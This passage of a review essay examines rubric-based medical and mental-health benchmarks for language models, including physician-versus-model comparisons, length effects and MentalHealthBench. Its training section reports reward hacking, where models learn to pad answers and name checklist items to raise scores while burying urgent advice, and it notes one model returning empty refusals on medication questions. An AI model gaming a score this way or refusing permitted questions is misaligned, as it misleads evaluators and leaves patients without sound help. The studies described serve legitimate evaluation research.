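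For 285 randomly chosen cases, physicians from top-graded Chinese hospitals wrote answers, and a separate group of physicians scored them. The answers met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria (33.96%), an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria for each answer. The median was 9, and the middle half of the answers met between 6 and 14.

The researchers rounded the average to 10 and made it the threshold for their main measure, the *Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score*. An answer that meets nine or fewer criteria scores zero. The tenth criterion met and each one after it, up to the thirtieth, adds 1/21 of the full score, so an answer that meets *s* criteria, where *s* is at least 10, scores (*s* − 9)/21.

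| Criteria met | Share of the 30 criteria | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 33.3% | 1/21, or 4.8% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 11/21, or 52.4% |
| 30 | 100% | 21/21, or 100% |

The threshold is meant to stop a model from earning a respectable average with answers that each get a few scattered points. But it counts only the number of criteria met, whichever they are. An answer about chest pain could pass by meeting ten criteria on tone, diet and follow-up without mentioning an ambulance. Conjunctive scoring would prevent this by requiring an answer to meet particular criteria.

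Eleven models met between 39.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 52.1% (GPT-5.2) of the criteria on average. Each model's threshold score was about 20 points lower, with scores ranging from 17.8% to 32.9%. Zheng and colleagues take this gap as a sign that many answers earn isolated points without reaching the threshold.

Most of the gap comes from the formula, though. If every GPT-5.2 answer met exactly 15.6 criteria, the model's average, none would fall below ten. The threshold score would still be only about 32%, close to the actual 32.9%. The threshold score also ranks the 11 models in the same order as average accuracy does.

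About one answer in ten met eight or nine criteria, just short of the ten needed for any credit. In 160 cases, no model met ten. One of these cases concerned a cancer patient with lung inflammation probably caused by immunotherapy, and every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps.

Ten criteria is also a doubtful standard. Zheng and colleagues compare their method with the way medical schools set pass marks, but examiners at Leeds, for example, separately judge which students are borderline. Nobody made such a judgment about the 285 answers. The threshold reflects how much of a rubric these physicians typically covered, which may be more or less than a patient needs. Since the median was nine, at least half of the physicians' own answers would score zero.

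### Who wrote the answers and who marked them

The physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria and the weakest model's met almost 40%, but physicians graded the physicians' answers and GPT-5.1, which is much stricter, graded the models'. When GPT-5.1 and two groups of physicians graded the same model answers to 250 cases, GPT-5.1 found that the answers met 36.9% of the criteria, while the physician groups found that they met 51.0% and 54.3%. If physicians had graded all the answers, the models' average lead would be roughly 17 to 20 points, assuming the two samples of cases are about equally hard.

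The choice of cases also worked against the models. Physicians marked answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro before the benchmark was final, and the researchers removed the cases with scores above 50%. They did not remove cases that physicians found easy, which makes the models' lead more impressive. But the filter probably also kept the cases with the most demanding rubrics, on which anyone would score low, so the 34% is a poor estimate of how well a doctor would do on ordinary cases.

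Doctors still in training may have written most of the answers, since 80 of the 135 physicians in the pool that wrote and marked them were residents. Specialists might have met more of the case-specific criteria, such as those on the lung inflammation. But more experience doesn't always raise a checklist score. In the psychiatry examination, the family physicians scored below students.

### What doctors leave out

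Doctors write much shorter answers than models do. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark by Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, experts' answers average 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), physicians' answers average 62 words and GPT-5's average 386.

A short answer can lose points on ClinConsensus. In one case, a 62-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure has had chest tightness during exertion, followed by chest pain and sweating at night. A doctor advising a colleague might write, "Possible acute coronary syndrome. Send him to the emergency department now for an ECG and troponin." This is the most important advice, and it would earn a few points. But the rubric also has criteria for asking about missing information, explaining the purpose of treatment, covering options with and without drugs, warning about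 the risks of prescription drugs, planning follow-up and drawing on identifiable sources. The doctor may have left all this out because her colleague already knows it or because it can wait until the man is in the hospital.

Other criteria suit a chatbot better than a doctor. The physicians who wrote the rubrics could draw on a bank of 73 general criteria. One calls for encouraging users to work with health professionals, for example by stating that the information can't replace professional medical advice. A doctor has little reason to tell a patient this about her own advice. The models did best on recurring criteria of this general kind, which cover communication, disclaimers and safety rules. They met 60.2% of these, compared with 38.8% of the criteria on the clinical content of a particular case. If physicians lost most of their points on general criteria, their low scores would be a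 poor measure of the medical content of their answers. A breakdown of their scores by type of criterion would show where they lost points.

The physicians who wrote the cases also had far more time than a doctor has to write a reply. They spent between 8 and 16 hours on each case and its rubric. A rubric written over a day or two will contain many reasonable points that another competent doctor wouldn't think to include.

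A short answer doesn't have to score badly, however. Maurya and colleagues use the experts' answers as references and do not score them, but their point values allow a rough calculation. Their rubric applies the same 23 criteria to every question and gives the most points for correct conclusions and safe advice. Suppose an answer meets every criterion except the six on alternative diagnoses, follow-up, social circumstances, changing evidence, uncertainty and guideline sources. It would score 79%, just below the 80% that the benchmark requires for a "correct" answer. The best of the 22 models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 72.1%, so a doctor could miss all six criteria and still score above that average, provided her answer met all the others.

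Even then, the models had an advantage because their prompt included instructions to give doses and thresholds, cite guidelines, state how certain they were, and flag urgent conditions, all of which earn points under the rubric.

Doctors' answers fall short when the standard is a list of everything a good answer could contain, but the result can look very different when a doctor's answer is the standard. In *ThReadMed-QA*, a model grader compared each reply with a physician's answer and marked it as wrong, partially correct or correct. GPT-5 did best of the five models, but the grader marked only 41.2% of its replies as correct. Its longer replies scored no better than its shorter ones.

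### How much length could explain

OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench suggests that 500 extra characters add about three points, so an answer 300 words longer would gain about 12. In the length test from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, detailed answers were typically 1,400 to 1,700 Chinese characters longer than concise ones, which would add eight to ten points at the rate estimated in that paper.

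If ClinConsensus rewarded length at a similar rate, the difference in length between physicians' and models' answers could explain much, though probably not all, of the 17-to-20-point lead. Zheng and colleagues argue that their score doesn't simply reward verbosity, because the correlation between the length of a model's answer and its score is only about 0.05. But this figure combines easy and hard cases, and strong and weak models. Once the researchers controlled for the case and the model, the correlation rose to 0.21. Both figures come from models' answers alone, so they can't show what happens when an answer is as short as a doctor's.

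Extra length isn't necessarily padding. In that test, the instruction to answer in detail changed the content of the models' answers as well as their length. But rubrics give an addition the same credit whether it is useful or something the reader already knew. This also gives developers who train models on rubric criteria an easy way to raise scores.

### Ratings without a checklist

If the models' advantage came only from the rubrics, physicians who rate the answers without a rubric should prefer the doctors' answers. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in Kenya, in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. They collected answers to 507 cases written by nurses from recently trained doctors and five models. Experienced family physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven broad qualities,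 without knowing who had written it.

The doctors got lower ratings than all five models on nine of the eleven criteria. One of the largest gaps was in leaving out critical information, where the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models averaged between 4.16 and 4.68 (higher is better). That is unsurprising, since the doctors' answers had a median of 100 words and the models' had medians of 377 to 1,015. But the doctors also did worse on the severity of possible harm, scoring 3.16 against the models' 4.29 to 4.68, and on understanding the question. The raters found hardly any difference in how much unnecessary information the answers contained.

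These results suggest that the models' answers had real advantages, but the doctors and the models had different tasks. The doctors wrote by hand, usually for 10 to 15 minutes per case, and addressed a nurse whose basic training they could take for granted. More than half of the doctors had practiced for less than a year. The models' prompt cast them as a professor of primary health care. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed and that the raters may have recognized the models by the length and structure of their answers.

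In a later comparison, described in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI gave physicians unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, to write their answers. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers from people and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. The physicians' lower ratings are harder to attribute to haste in this comparison, but it comes from a product announcement that gives few details of the method.

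A smaller study of diabetes counseling, *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), had a similar result. Three clinicians rated each answer, and none scored their own. The median score was 4.5 for the model and 3.8 for the clinicians. The answers' lengths again differed markedly.

Rubrics alone therefore seem unlikely to create the models' lead. But raters may still give credit for length and polish, just as a rubric can. A better test would give doctors and models the same reader, instructions and word limit. Mwaniki and colleagues propose part of this test for future work. They would restrict models to the style a doctor uses to advise a nurse and examine whether the shorter advice is easier to use.

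## Training a model on the criteria: higher scores, worse answers

Developers use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score called a *reward*. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those with the higher rewards. A program can score an answer to a mathematics problem by checking the result, but no program can check most medical answers this way, so developers use the rubric score as the reward.

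Training a model on a rubric tests the rubric more severely than using it as a benchmark does. Over hundreds of rounds, the model learns to do whatever raises its score, including things the rubric was never meant to reward. If padding an answer earns points, the trained model will probably pad its answers. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score goes up while the quality it is supposed to measure goes down.

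### Higher coverage, lower consensus scores

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions that each had roughly 30 criteria written by language models. None of the criteria had negative points, and the reward was the usual additive score.

The researchers then tested how well the model's HealthBench answers covered the criteria that physicians had written for each conversation. They separately scored the model on the consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the consensus score from 54.1 to 26.0. With a model twice as large, coverage rose by five points while the consensus score fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

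The trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times as long as before training. One user in the benchmark writes only, "My baby has a fever." Under two consensus criteria, the answer should recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the advice in text, and should either find out the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, roughly 1,600 words, and met neither criterion. In another case, it first advised calling 911 more than 2,000 characters into its answer.

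All these verdicts came from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and no clinician rated the trained model's answers. The drop on the consensus criteria varied widely by grader, from 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and only 8 with a model related to the training grader. Measured against the HealthBench physicians' verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Its lowest score was on criteria about response depth, at 0.45 compared with the physicians' 0.57, and those criteria matter most for answers that may be too long.

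The direction of the change is better supported. Two graders also compared the answers side by side without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%.

### What earned points

The researchers could see part of the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had the training grader score them again. The table gives the change in reward, in points out of 100. The last two columns use regrouped versions of the criteria, explained below.

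| Edit to the answer | Additive scoring | Same criteria, grouped | Groups rewritten with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With additive scoring, an answer gained 7.3 points for naming a checklist item without elaborating. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore drop that advice, name one more item and score about six points higher. The unnecessary test did not lower the score because no criterion ruled it out.

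Adding correct and relevant material earned far more, 22.7 points, even though no criterion required it. The grader may have given credit for criteria that this material resembled but didn't meet.

The effect of training on summed rubric points varied by field. The researchers also trained separate models on science, general dialogue and writing, and tested each model on four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. The medical model's score fell by 28.9 points, the science model's by 11.2 and the dialogue model's by 7.1, while the writing model's rose by 16. Merely naming an item earned the most credit in medicine. The researchers can't fully explain the writing model's improvement.

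### Shorter answers and regrouped criteria

The researchers repeated the training with one change at a time to find what caused the medical model's decline. Each trained model's result is an average of three runs.

| How the model was trained | Consensus score | Coverage | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
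| Additive scoring, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive scoring, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Groups rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but recovered only about one point of the 28 lost. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria and removing the points for formatting didn't help either. But when the researchers sorted the criteria into groups, without rewording them, and gave credit only for complete groups, the consensus score recovered by 8.9 points, almost a third of the loss. The answers were still more than 10,000 characters long.

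The researchers conclude that how the points are combined matters more than length. Their test of length is limited evidence for this, because the "short" answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. In another version, the researchers penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behavior. Its answers then averaged 4,100 characters and its consensus score was 49.3, but coverage rose by less than two points over the untrained model. The researchers reasonably say that this model had barely learned anything, but they didn't test a model that gained coverage through additive scoring while keeping its answers at the original length.

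In the version with one overall score, the grader read the whole checklist and then rated the answer from 1 to 10, much as an OSCE examiner gives a global rating after completing a checklist. This version worked as well as the most elaborate grouping. A checklist may therefore be more useful in training as a guide to overall judgment than as a list of items to reward separately.

Better coverage evidently doesn't require a worse consensus score, although the researchers describe the remaining gap to the untrained model as a trade-off, since that model wrote cautious answers that missed most of what the full rubrics asked for. In another comparison, they trained the model to imitate example answers instead of rewarding it for points. Each example was the best of six according to the rubric. This version scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, above the untrained model, and its coverage was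 about the same as that of the best regrouped version. However, it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, the medical exam benchmark.

### Giving credit for complete groups

The grouped versions use conjunctive scoring. Each criterion counts as satisfied if the answer does what a positive criterion asks or avoids what a penalty criterion describes. If every criterion in group *k* is satisfied, *s*ₖ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The group's weight, *w*ₖ, is the sum of its criteria's points, ignoring minus signs. With *K* groups, the score is:

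(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ), where the last term is for *k* = *K*.

In the chest-pressure example, additive scoring gave the detailed answer 0.60 and the brief one 0.56, although only the brief one told the user to call emergency services. Suppose a physician sorts the five criteria into two groups:

| Group | Weight | Detailed answer | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|---|
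| Calls for emergency services and doesn't advise waiting | 10 + 8 = 18 | incomplete | complete |
| Names a heart attack, gives correct aspirin advice and uses plain language | 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 | complete | incomplete |
| Score | | 15/33 = 0.45 | 18/33 = 0.55 |

The brief answer now scores higher, as it should, but this depends on the grouping. If the physician had put the aspirin advice in the first group, as something to do right away, neither answer would complete that group. The detailed answer would score 10/33, or 0.30, for naming a heart attack in plain language, and the brief answer would score zero. A badly chosen group can penalize a good short answer even more than a plain sum does.

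Grouping also changes how much a model gains by meeting one more criterion. If the model meets the rest of the group's criteria only one time in ten, meeting the last one earns the group's points only one time in ten, so it gains little from a stray mention unless it also meets the others.

For the rewritten version, a language model sorted the 20 to 30 criteria for each question into two to five groups. It wrote a short description of each group, ending with a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the whole group fail. The grader then gave one verdict per group. Removing the failure clauses lowered the consensus score by 2.3 points. On the question about the feverish baby, the model trained on these groups replied with 5,277 characters, about half as many, and met both criteria.

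Points from different groups are still added together, however. One question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The group for recognizing the emergency had 59 of the 233 points, and the group for possible causes had 118. An answer that failed the emergency group could still earn about three-quarters of the points. In the editing test, deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points, even with the rewritten groups. Many of the original answers may have already failed the relevant group and had no points there to lose.

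### Missing criteria

Researchers at Scale AI had already found that a model could score higher on its rubric and get worse overall, but they explained it differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to what the rubrics leave out. A physician can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

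They first separated this problem from errors by the grader. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the grader and once with the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. Three stronger models checked the graders' verdicts. With GPT-4o mini, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Across the medical runs and similar ones in science, about a third of the mistakes came from the grader marking a criterion with several requirements as met when the answer satisfied only some of those requirements.

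Training with a better grader, gpt-oss-120b, didn't solve the problem. The three strong models picked the trained model over the untrained one on 86% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but picked the untrained model on 78% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised the rating for completeness by 1.1 points but lowered the ratings for factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

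In these rubrics, criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 9%. The trained model met more of the inclusion criteria and slightly fewer of the criteria about errors or unwanted content. As it met more inclusion criteria, its answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. The share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many inclusion criteria an answer met.

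The instructions to the graders may have contributed to the reversal. Graders had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for judging medical answers, but they make the result depend more on length than "rubric-free" implies. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once, and describe the link between the missing criteria and the decline as a correlation.

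The effect was weaker on HealthBench, where criteria about errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight. With the rubric, graders preferred the trained model in 68% of the pairs that had a winner. Without it, they preferred the untrained model in 57%, and the untrained model's average overall rating was only 0.24 points higher. This fits the explanation about missing criteria. However, the model was trained on model-written rubrics and only tested on HealthBench, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it trained on the physicians' criteria.

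*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents the way points are combined as an alternative explanation to missing criteria, but its results support both. In one experiment, the researchers kept additive scoring and added one criterion to every rubric, worth between a sixth and a third of the total points. It asked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. The consensus score rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it had from grouping alone. Adding the same criterion to the rewritten groups raised their score from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers don't count this as part of their method because the new criterion asks for almost the same thing as the consensus criteria. That is fair when judging the method, but the result still shows that a missing criterion can lower the consensus score about as much as a poor way of combining points.

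Other researchers are trying to fix the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing a rubric's faults before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) describes revising the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step.

### Studies that report gains

Training on rubrics can also greatly raise benchmark scores. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench Hard from 6.3 to 39.0, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The small model outscored the three much larger models that had written its training criteria: GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 Mini scored highest of the three, at 37.7.

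The researchers took precautions against the problems above. They kept a criterion only if all three models had proposed something equivalent, and they added two general criteria, factual correctness and appropriateness, to every rubric. They also penalized very long answers. The grader gave no points for missing information and deducted a point for a wrong claim. Switching from met-or-not-met verdicts to this grading system raised the score from 32.7 to 36.4.

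Even then, a correct claim could make up for a wrong one. An answer with two correct claims and one wrong one earned the same reward as an answer with one correct claim and two omissions. When all eight answers to a question had the same reward, the researchers had a model compare whole answers in pairs, which brought the score to 39.0.

The model gained much less on tests without rubrics, and on some it got worse. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical exam questions, it improved only from 16.6% to 17.0%, while GPT-5 Mini scored 45.1%. The trained model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 71.8% on questions about medical research and from 87.3% to 74.7% on a test of following instructions. It had learned to write answers that earn HealthBench points but hadn't acquired GPT-5 Mini's medical knowledge. Two medical experts preferred the combined criteria to those from a single model, but they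 didn't rate the trained model's answers.

Yang and colleagues, who developed Health-SCORE, instead started from physicians' criteria. They condensed the HealthBench criteria for health data tasks into 29 general principles, such as not inventing laboratory results, and rewarded a model for following those relevant to each question. They report that this worked about as well as training on the physicians' full rubrics, at a much lower cost. The principles include penalties, and they tested the models on physicians' criteria that weren't part of the reward.

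Neither study contradicts *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which training with additive scoring also raised HealthBench coverage. HealthBench Hard uses the same kind of rubric as the full benchmark, so a higher score there can't rule out a lower consensus score. To check for a drop, researchers would have to report both scores for the same answers, and preferably have clinicians compare them with the untrained model's answers.

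### What a length adjustment would catch

OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench, which subtracts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, can also expose some gains of this kind. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 21.2 to 30.8, while its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The adjustment would lower those scores to about 20.8 and 22.2, reducing the gain from almost ten points to less than two. This is much closer to the result from the graders who had no rubric, who found the answers slightly worse.

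The adjustment doesn't rule out gains from longer answers. On HealthBench Professional, the rate is only 1.47 points per 500 characters. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's answers there were about 500 characters longer than GPT-5.4's and scored 5.3 points higher before the adjustment and 3.7 points higher after it.

For the 11,700-character answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the adjustment would reduce the trained model's coverage from 32.1 to about −26, compared with 21 for the untrained model. The adjustment rate comes from models that usually write far shorter answers, so these numbers show little more than that something had gone wrong.

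The adjustment would also make lowering the length limit look like a successful fix when it was ineffective. The model trained with the lower limit would score about 2 points, 28 more than the model trained without the lower limit, even though its consensus score was only one point higher.

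## MentalHealthBench: criteria for conversations about mental health

The training experiments showed that a model can learn to include more checklist items and still write worse answers. This risk is probably greater in conversations about mental health, because a reply with the right content can still fail if its tone is wrong or if it gives advice before the person has explained the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, which has criteria for clinical accuracy and for qualities such as empathy and respect for a person's choices.

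### How OpenAI built the benchmark

According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance. OpenAI wanted to cover everyday stress and difficult relationships too.

Other organizations' results suggest that obvious emergencies alone give too favorable a picture. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with things like role-play about suicide. In mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini—Avoid Harm* (2026), all the models did worse in conversations about eating disorders than in those about suicide risk, because they missed subtle signs of a crisis. (Mpathic works with AI developers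 and was announcing its own benchmark.)

MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, a Spanish-language summary of the technical report, reports that 53.5% are non-acute, 18.2% are high severity and 28.3% are emergencies. The users include adults, teenagers aged 13 to 17, caregivers and clinicians. OpenAI cautions that the mix of topics doesn't match how often they come up in ChatGPT.

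More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries contributed to MentalHealthBench. For each conversation, two of them wrote criteria independently and a third reviewed the proposals. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, depending on its clinical importance. Having two clinicians write criteria makes the rubric less likely to omit something that one of them overlooked. Writing separately may also keep them from settling on only routine items, as Chumley noted experts do when they draft a checklist together.

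OpenAI generated four replies per model and had GPT-5.6 Sol grade them. Diario TI reports that models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation is. Physicians who marked the original HealthBench answers also disagreed most about context seeking and emergency referrals. Models may therefore lose some points here because there is no settled view on when a reply should ask for more context or urge emergency help.

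Diario TI also points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the results, so the scores are not an independent clinical validation.

OpenAI also consulted 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional or mental health support. They considered only non-acute conversations, and OpenAI concluded that their views complement professional judgment but can't replace clinical and safety guidance. That is reasonable for emergencies, but users are probably better judges than psychiatrists of whether a reply feels patronizing. Still, 44 people are too few to settle that question across 16 countries, and none were teenagers, although the benchmark includes teenage users.

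### Writing tone into a criterion

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces HealthBench's standard grading instructions in full, including some short sample criteria. For one of these, "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious", the grader only has to find that single piece of advice in the reply. Another, "Is overly verbose", penalizes length, so the grader must decide how long is too long for the person asking. Four paragraphs may suit a psychiatrist asking about lithium but overwhelm somebody having a panic attack.

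Many qualities of a good reply about mental health are closer to the second kind. Suppose a woman writes, "I stopped my sertraline two weeks ago because it made me feel numb. I don't want a lecture. How do I get through this week?" Sertraline is an antidepressant. An invented rubric for the reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | What the grader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how her mood has been since she stopped | +6 | Very little |
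| Explains that stopping suddenly can cause symptoms such as dizziness | +5 | Whether the explanation is clear enough to help her |
| Acknowledges numbness as a real reason for stopping | +4 | Whether the sentence sounds sincere or formulaic |
| Lectures her about stopping | −6 | When a warning becomes a lecture |
| Sends her to emergency services without any sign of danger | −5 | Whether her message contains a sign of danger |

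An author could make some of these more precise. For example, "Asks about her mood before giving advice" lets a grader check timing within a reply. Respect for her choices is harder to make precise. A criterion could require the reply to leave the decision about the drug to her, but a reply could say the decision is hers and still press her to restart the drug in the rest of its sentences.

A high score for tone is also a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the reply. In Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, ChatGPT received a perfect score for expressing empathy or concern but ranked near the bottom overall because it often didn't go on to offer practical guidance or referrals.

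### A five-way tie

HealthBench has no labels for medical specialties, so developers can't get a model's mental health score from the published results. Flathers and colleagues, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, picked out the conversations about mental health. A language model screened all 5,000 conversations, and three licensed clinicians reviewed the 641 that it marked as relevant or borderline. The researchers also mixed in 150 conversations that the model had rejected, without telling the clinicians. The clinicians judged nine of these to be about mental health, so the researchers searched the rejected conversations again and found 14 more. The final set, HealthBench-Psych, has 610 conversations.

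The researchers tested 20 models on it and averaged the scores from three graders made by different companies. Five models came out on top:

| Model | Score (out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.7 | 60.6–64.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 60.5–64.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 59.8–64.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 61.2 | 58.9–63.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0 | 58.9–62.9 |

No difference between any two of them was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making ten comparisons. The set can separate models that are further apart, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 17.6. The three graders ranked the 20 models almost identically, though the most lenient scored answers about 12 points higher than the strictest.

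A tie of this kind means that 610 conversations are too few to establish which model has the higher average, though the models may still differ in particular situations. The largest topic is mental health around pregnancy and birth, with 112 conversations, followed by anxiety with 84. Only 19 are about suicide or self-harm. If one of the tied models scored zero on all 19, its average would fall by about two points, roughly the distance between first and fifth place.

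*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) counts mental health conversations in HealthBench differently and finds 332. Postpartum depression accounts for 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis for 4.5%, eating disorders for 1.5% (about five conversations) and psychosis for 0.9% (about three). A tie between models on HealthBench therefore gives almost no information about how they compare on eating disorders, where mpathic found every model weak. MentalHealthBench should be more useful for comparing how models respond to crises, because it has around 340 emergencies.

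The order within the tie also depends on scoring decisions. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal in ten conversations, mostly about psychiatric medication or from clinicians asking about patient care. Without those ten, it would score 63.1, above Kimi K2.6. Length could matter as much, because HealthBench-Psych uses HealthBench's original scoring, without OpenAI's later length adjustment. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about 550 characters shorter than GPT-5.5's, which amounts to roughly three points under that adjustment. If their answers about mental health differ in length by a similar amount, the adjustment would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of GPT-5.5.

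Scores on the subset are also close to scores on HealthBench as a whole. For example, GPT-4.1, grading its own answers, scored 48.3 on the subset and 48 on the full benchmark. Models may be about as good at mental health questions as they are at general health questions. But the rubrics may also reward much the same things on every topic, such as completeness, and so measure little that is specific to mental health.

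### Rating whole answers and whole conversations

*CounselBench* uses ratings instead of a separate checklist for each question. It contains 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer anonymous users. Each question has answers from GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, plus the therapist's answer with the most votes. One hundred mental health professionals gave 2,000 evaluations of these 400 answers, or five per answer. More than 70% of the professionals were licensed, according to USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*.

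Each evaluation covered six dimensions: overall quality, empathy, specificity, factual consistency, toxicity, and whether the answer gave medical advice that a therapist shouldn't give. The professionals also marked the passages they objected to and explained their ratings in writing, which makes the ratings much more informative than scores alone. The models scored well on several dimensions, but the professionals repeatedly found advice that was too general or not adapted to the person. A rubric written in advance would identify such advice only if its author had expected it.

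The ratings also depend on the role the raters have in mind. The most notable safety problem the raters flagged was unauthorized medical advice. HealthBench-Psych has 69 conversations about psychiatric medication, and a physician's rubric for these may well give points for advice that a therapist would have to leave to a doctor.

In *CounselBench*, language models used as judges consistently rated answers too highly and overlooked safety problems that the professionals had identified. *CARE-MH* (2026) reproduces a version of the instructions for model judges, which asks for the ratings "without any explanation". Researchers would therefore have no written reasons to examine when such a judge missed a danger.

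*CounselBench* and HealthBench each grade one reply, so neither can show what happens over a longer conversation. In *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a language model played a patient with a detailed life history and talked with the model under test for several turns. A third model read the whole conversation and rated it from 1 to 6 on five axes, including clinical accuracy and the relationship with the patient. Psychologists designed the patient profiles and the rating guidelines. The conversations are new each time, so a developer can't train a model on fixed test questions.

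All 12 models averaged below 4. They scored particularly low on an axis for problems typical of AI, such as unnatural or wordy text, and did worse in longer conversations and with patients who had severe symptoms. A test of single replies would miss the decline in longer conversations, and it would not detect a model that handles each message acceptably but never returns to something the patient mentioned at the start.

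The drawback is that experts agree less about what counts as good. Four psychologists rated conversations between simulated patients and three models. For each patient, the researchers checked how often two psychologists agreed on which of two models had done better. Pairs of psychologists agreed between 53% and 76% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The model judge agreed with individual psychologists between 56% and 77% of the time. It matched their ratings about as well as another psychologist did, but for some pairs that is barely better than chance. The judge had also seen five example conversations with the same psychologists' average scores.

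The main argument for breaking mental health conversations into criteria, even though something is lost, is that experts who can't agree on which session was better may still agree on whether a reply asked about suicidal thoughts.

### Do penalties catch harm or reward caution?

MentalHealthBench seems to use penalties heavily. More than half of its criteria that name "at least one" of several behaviors are penalties. Some penalties are clearly needed, as in the first chest-pain example with the ten aspirin tablets.

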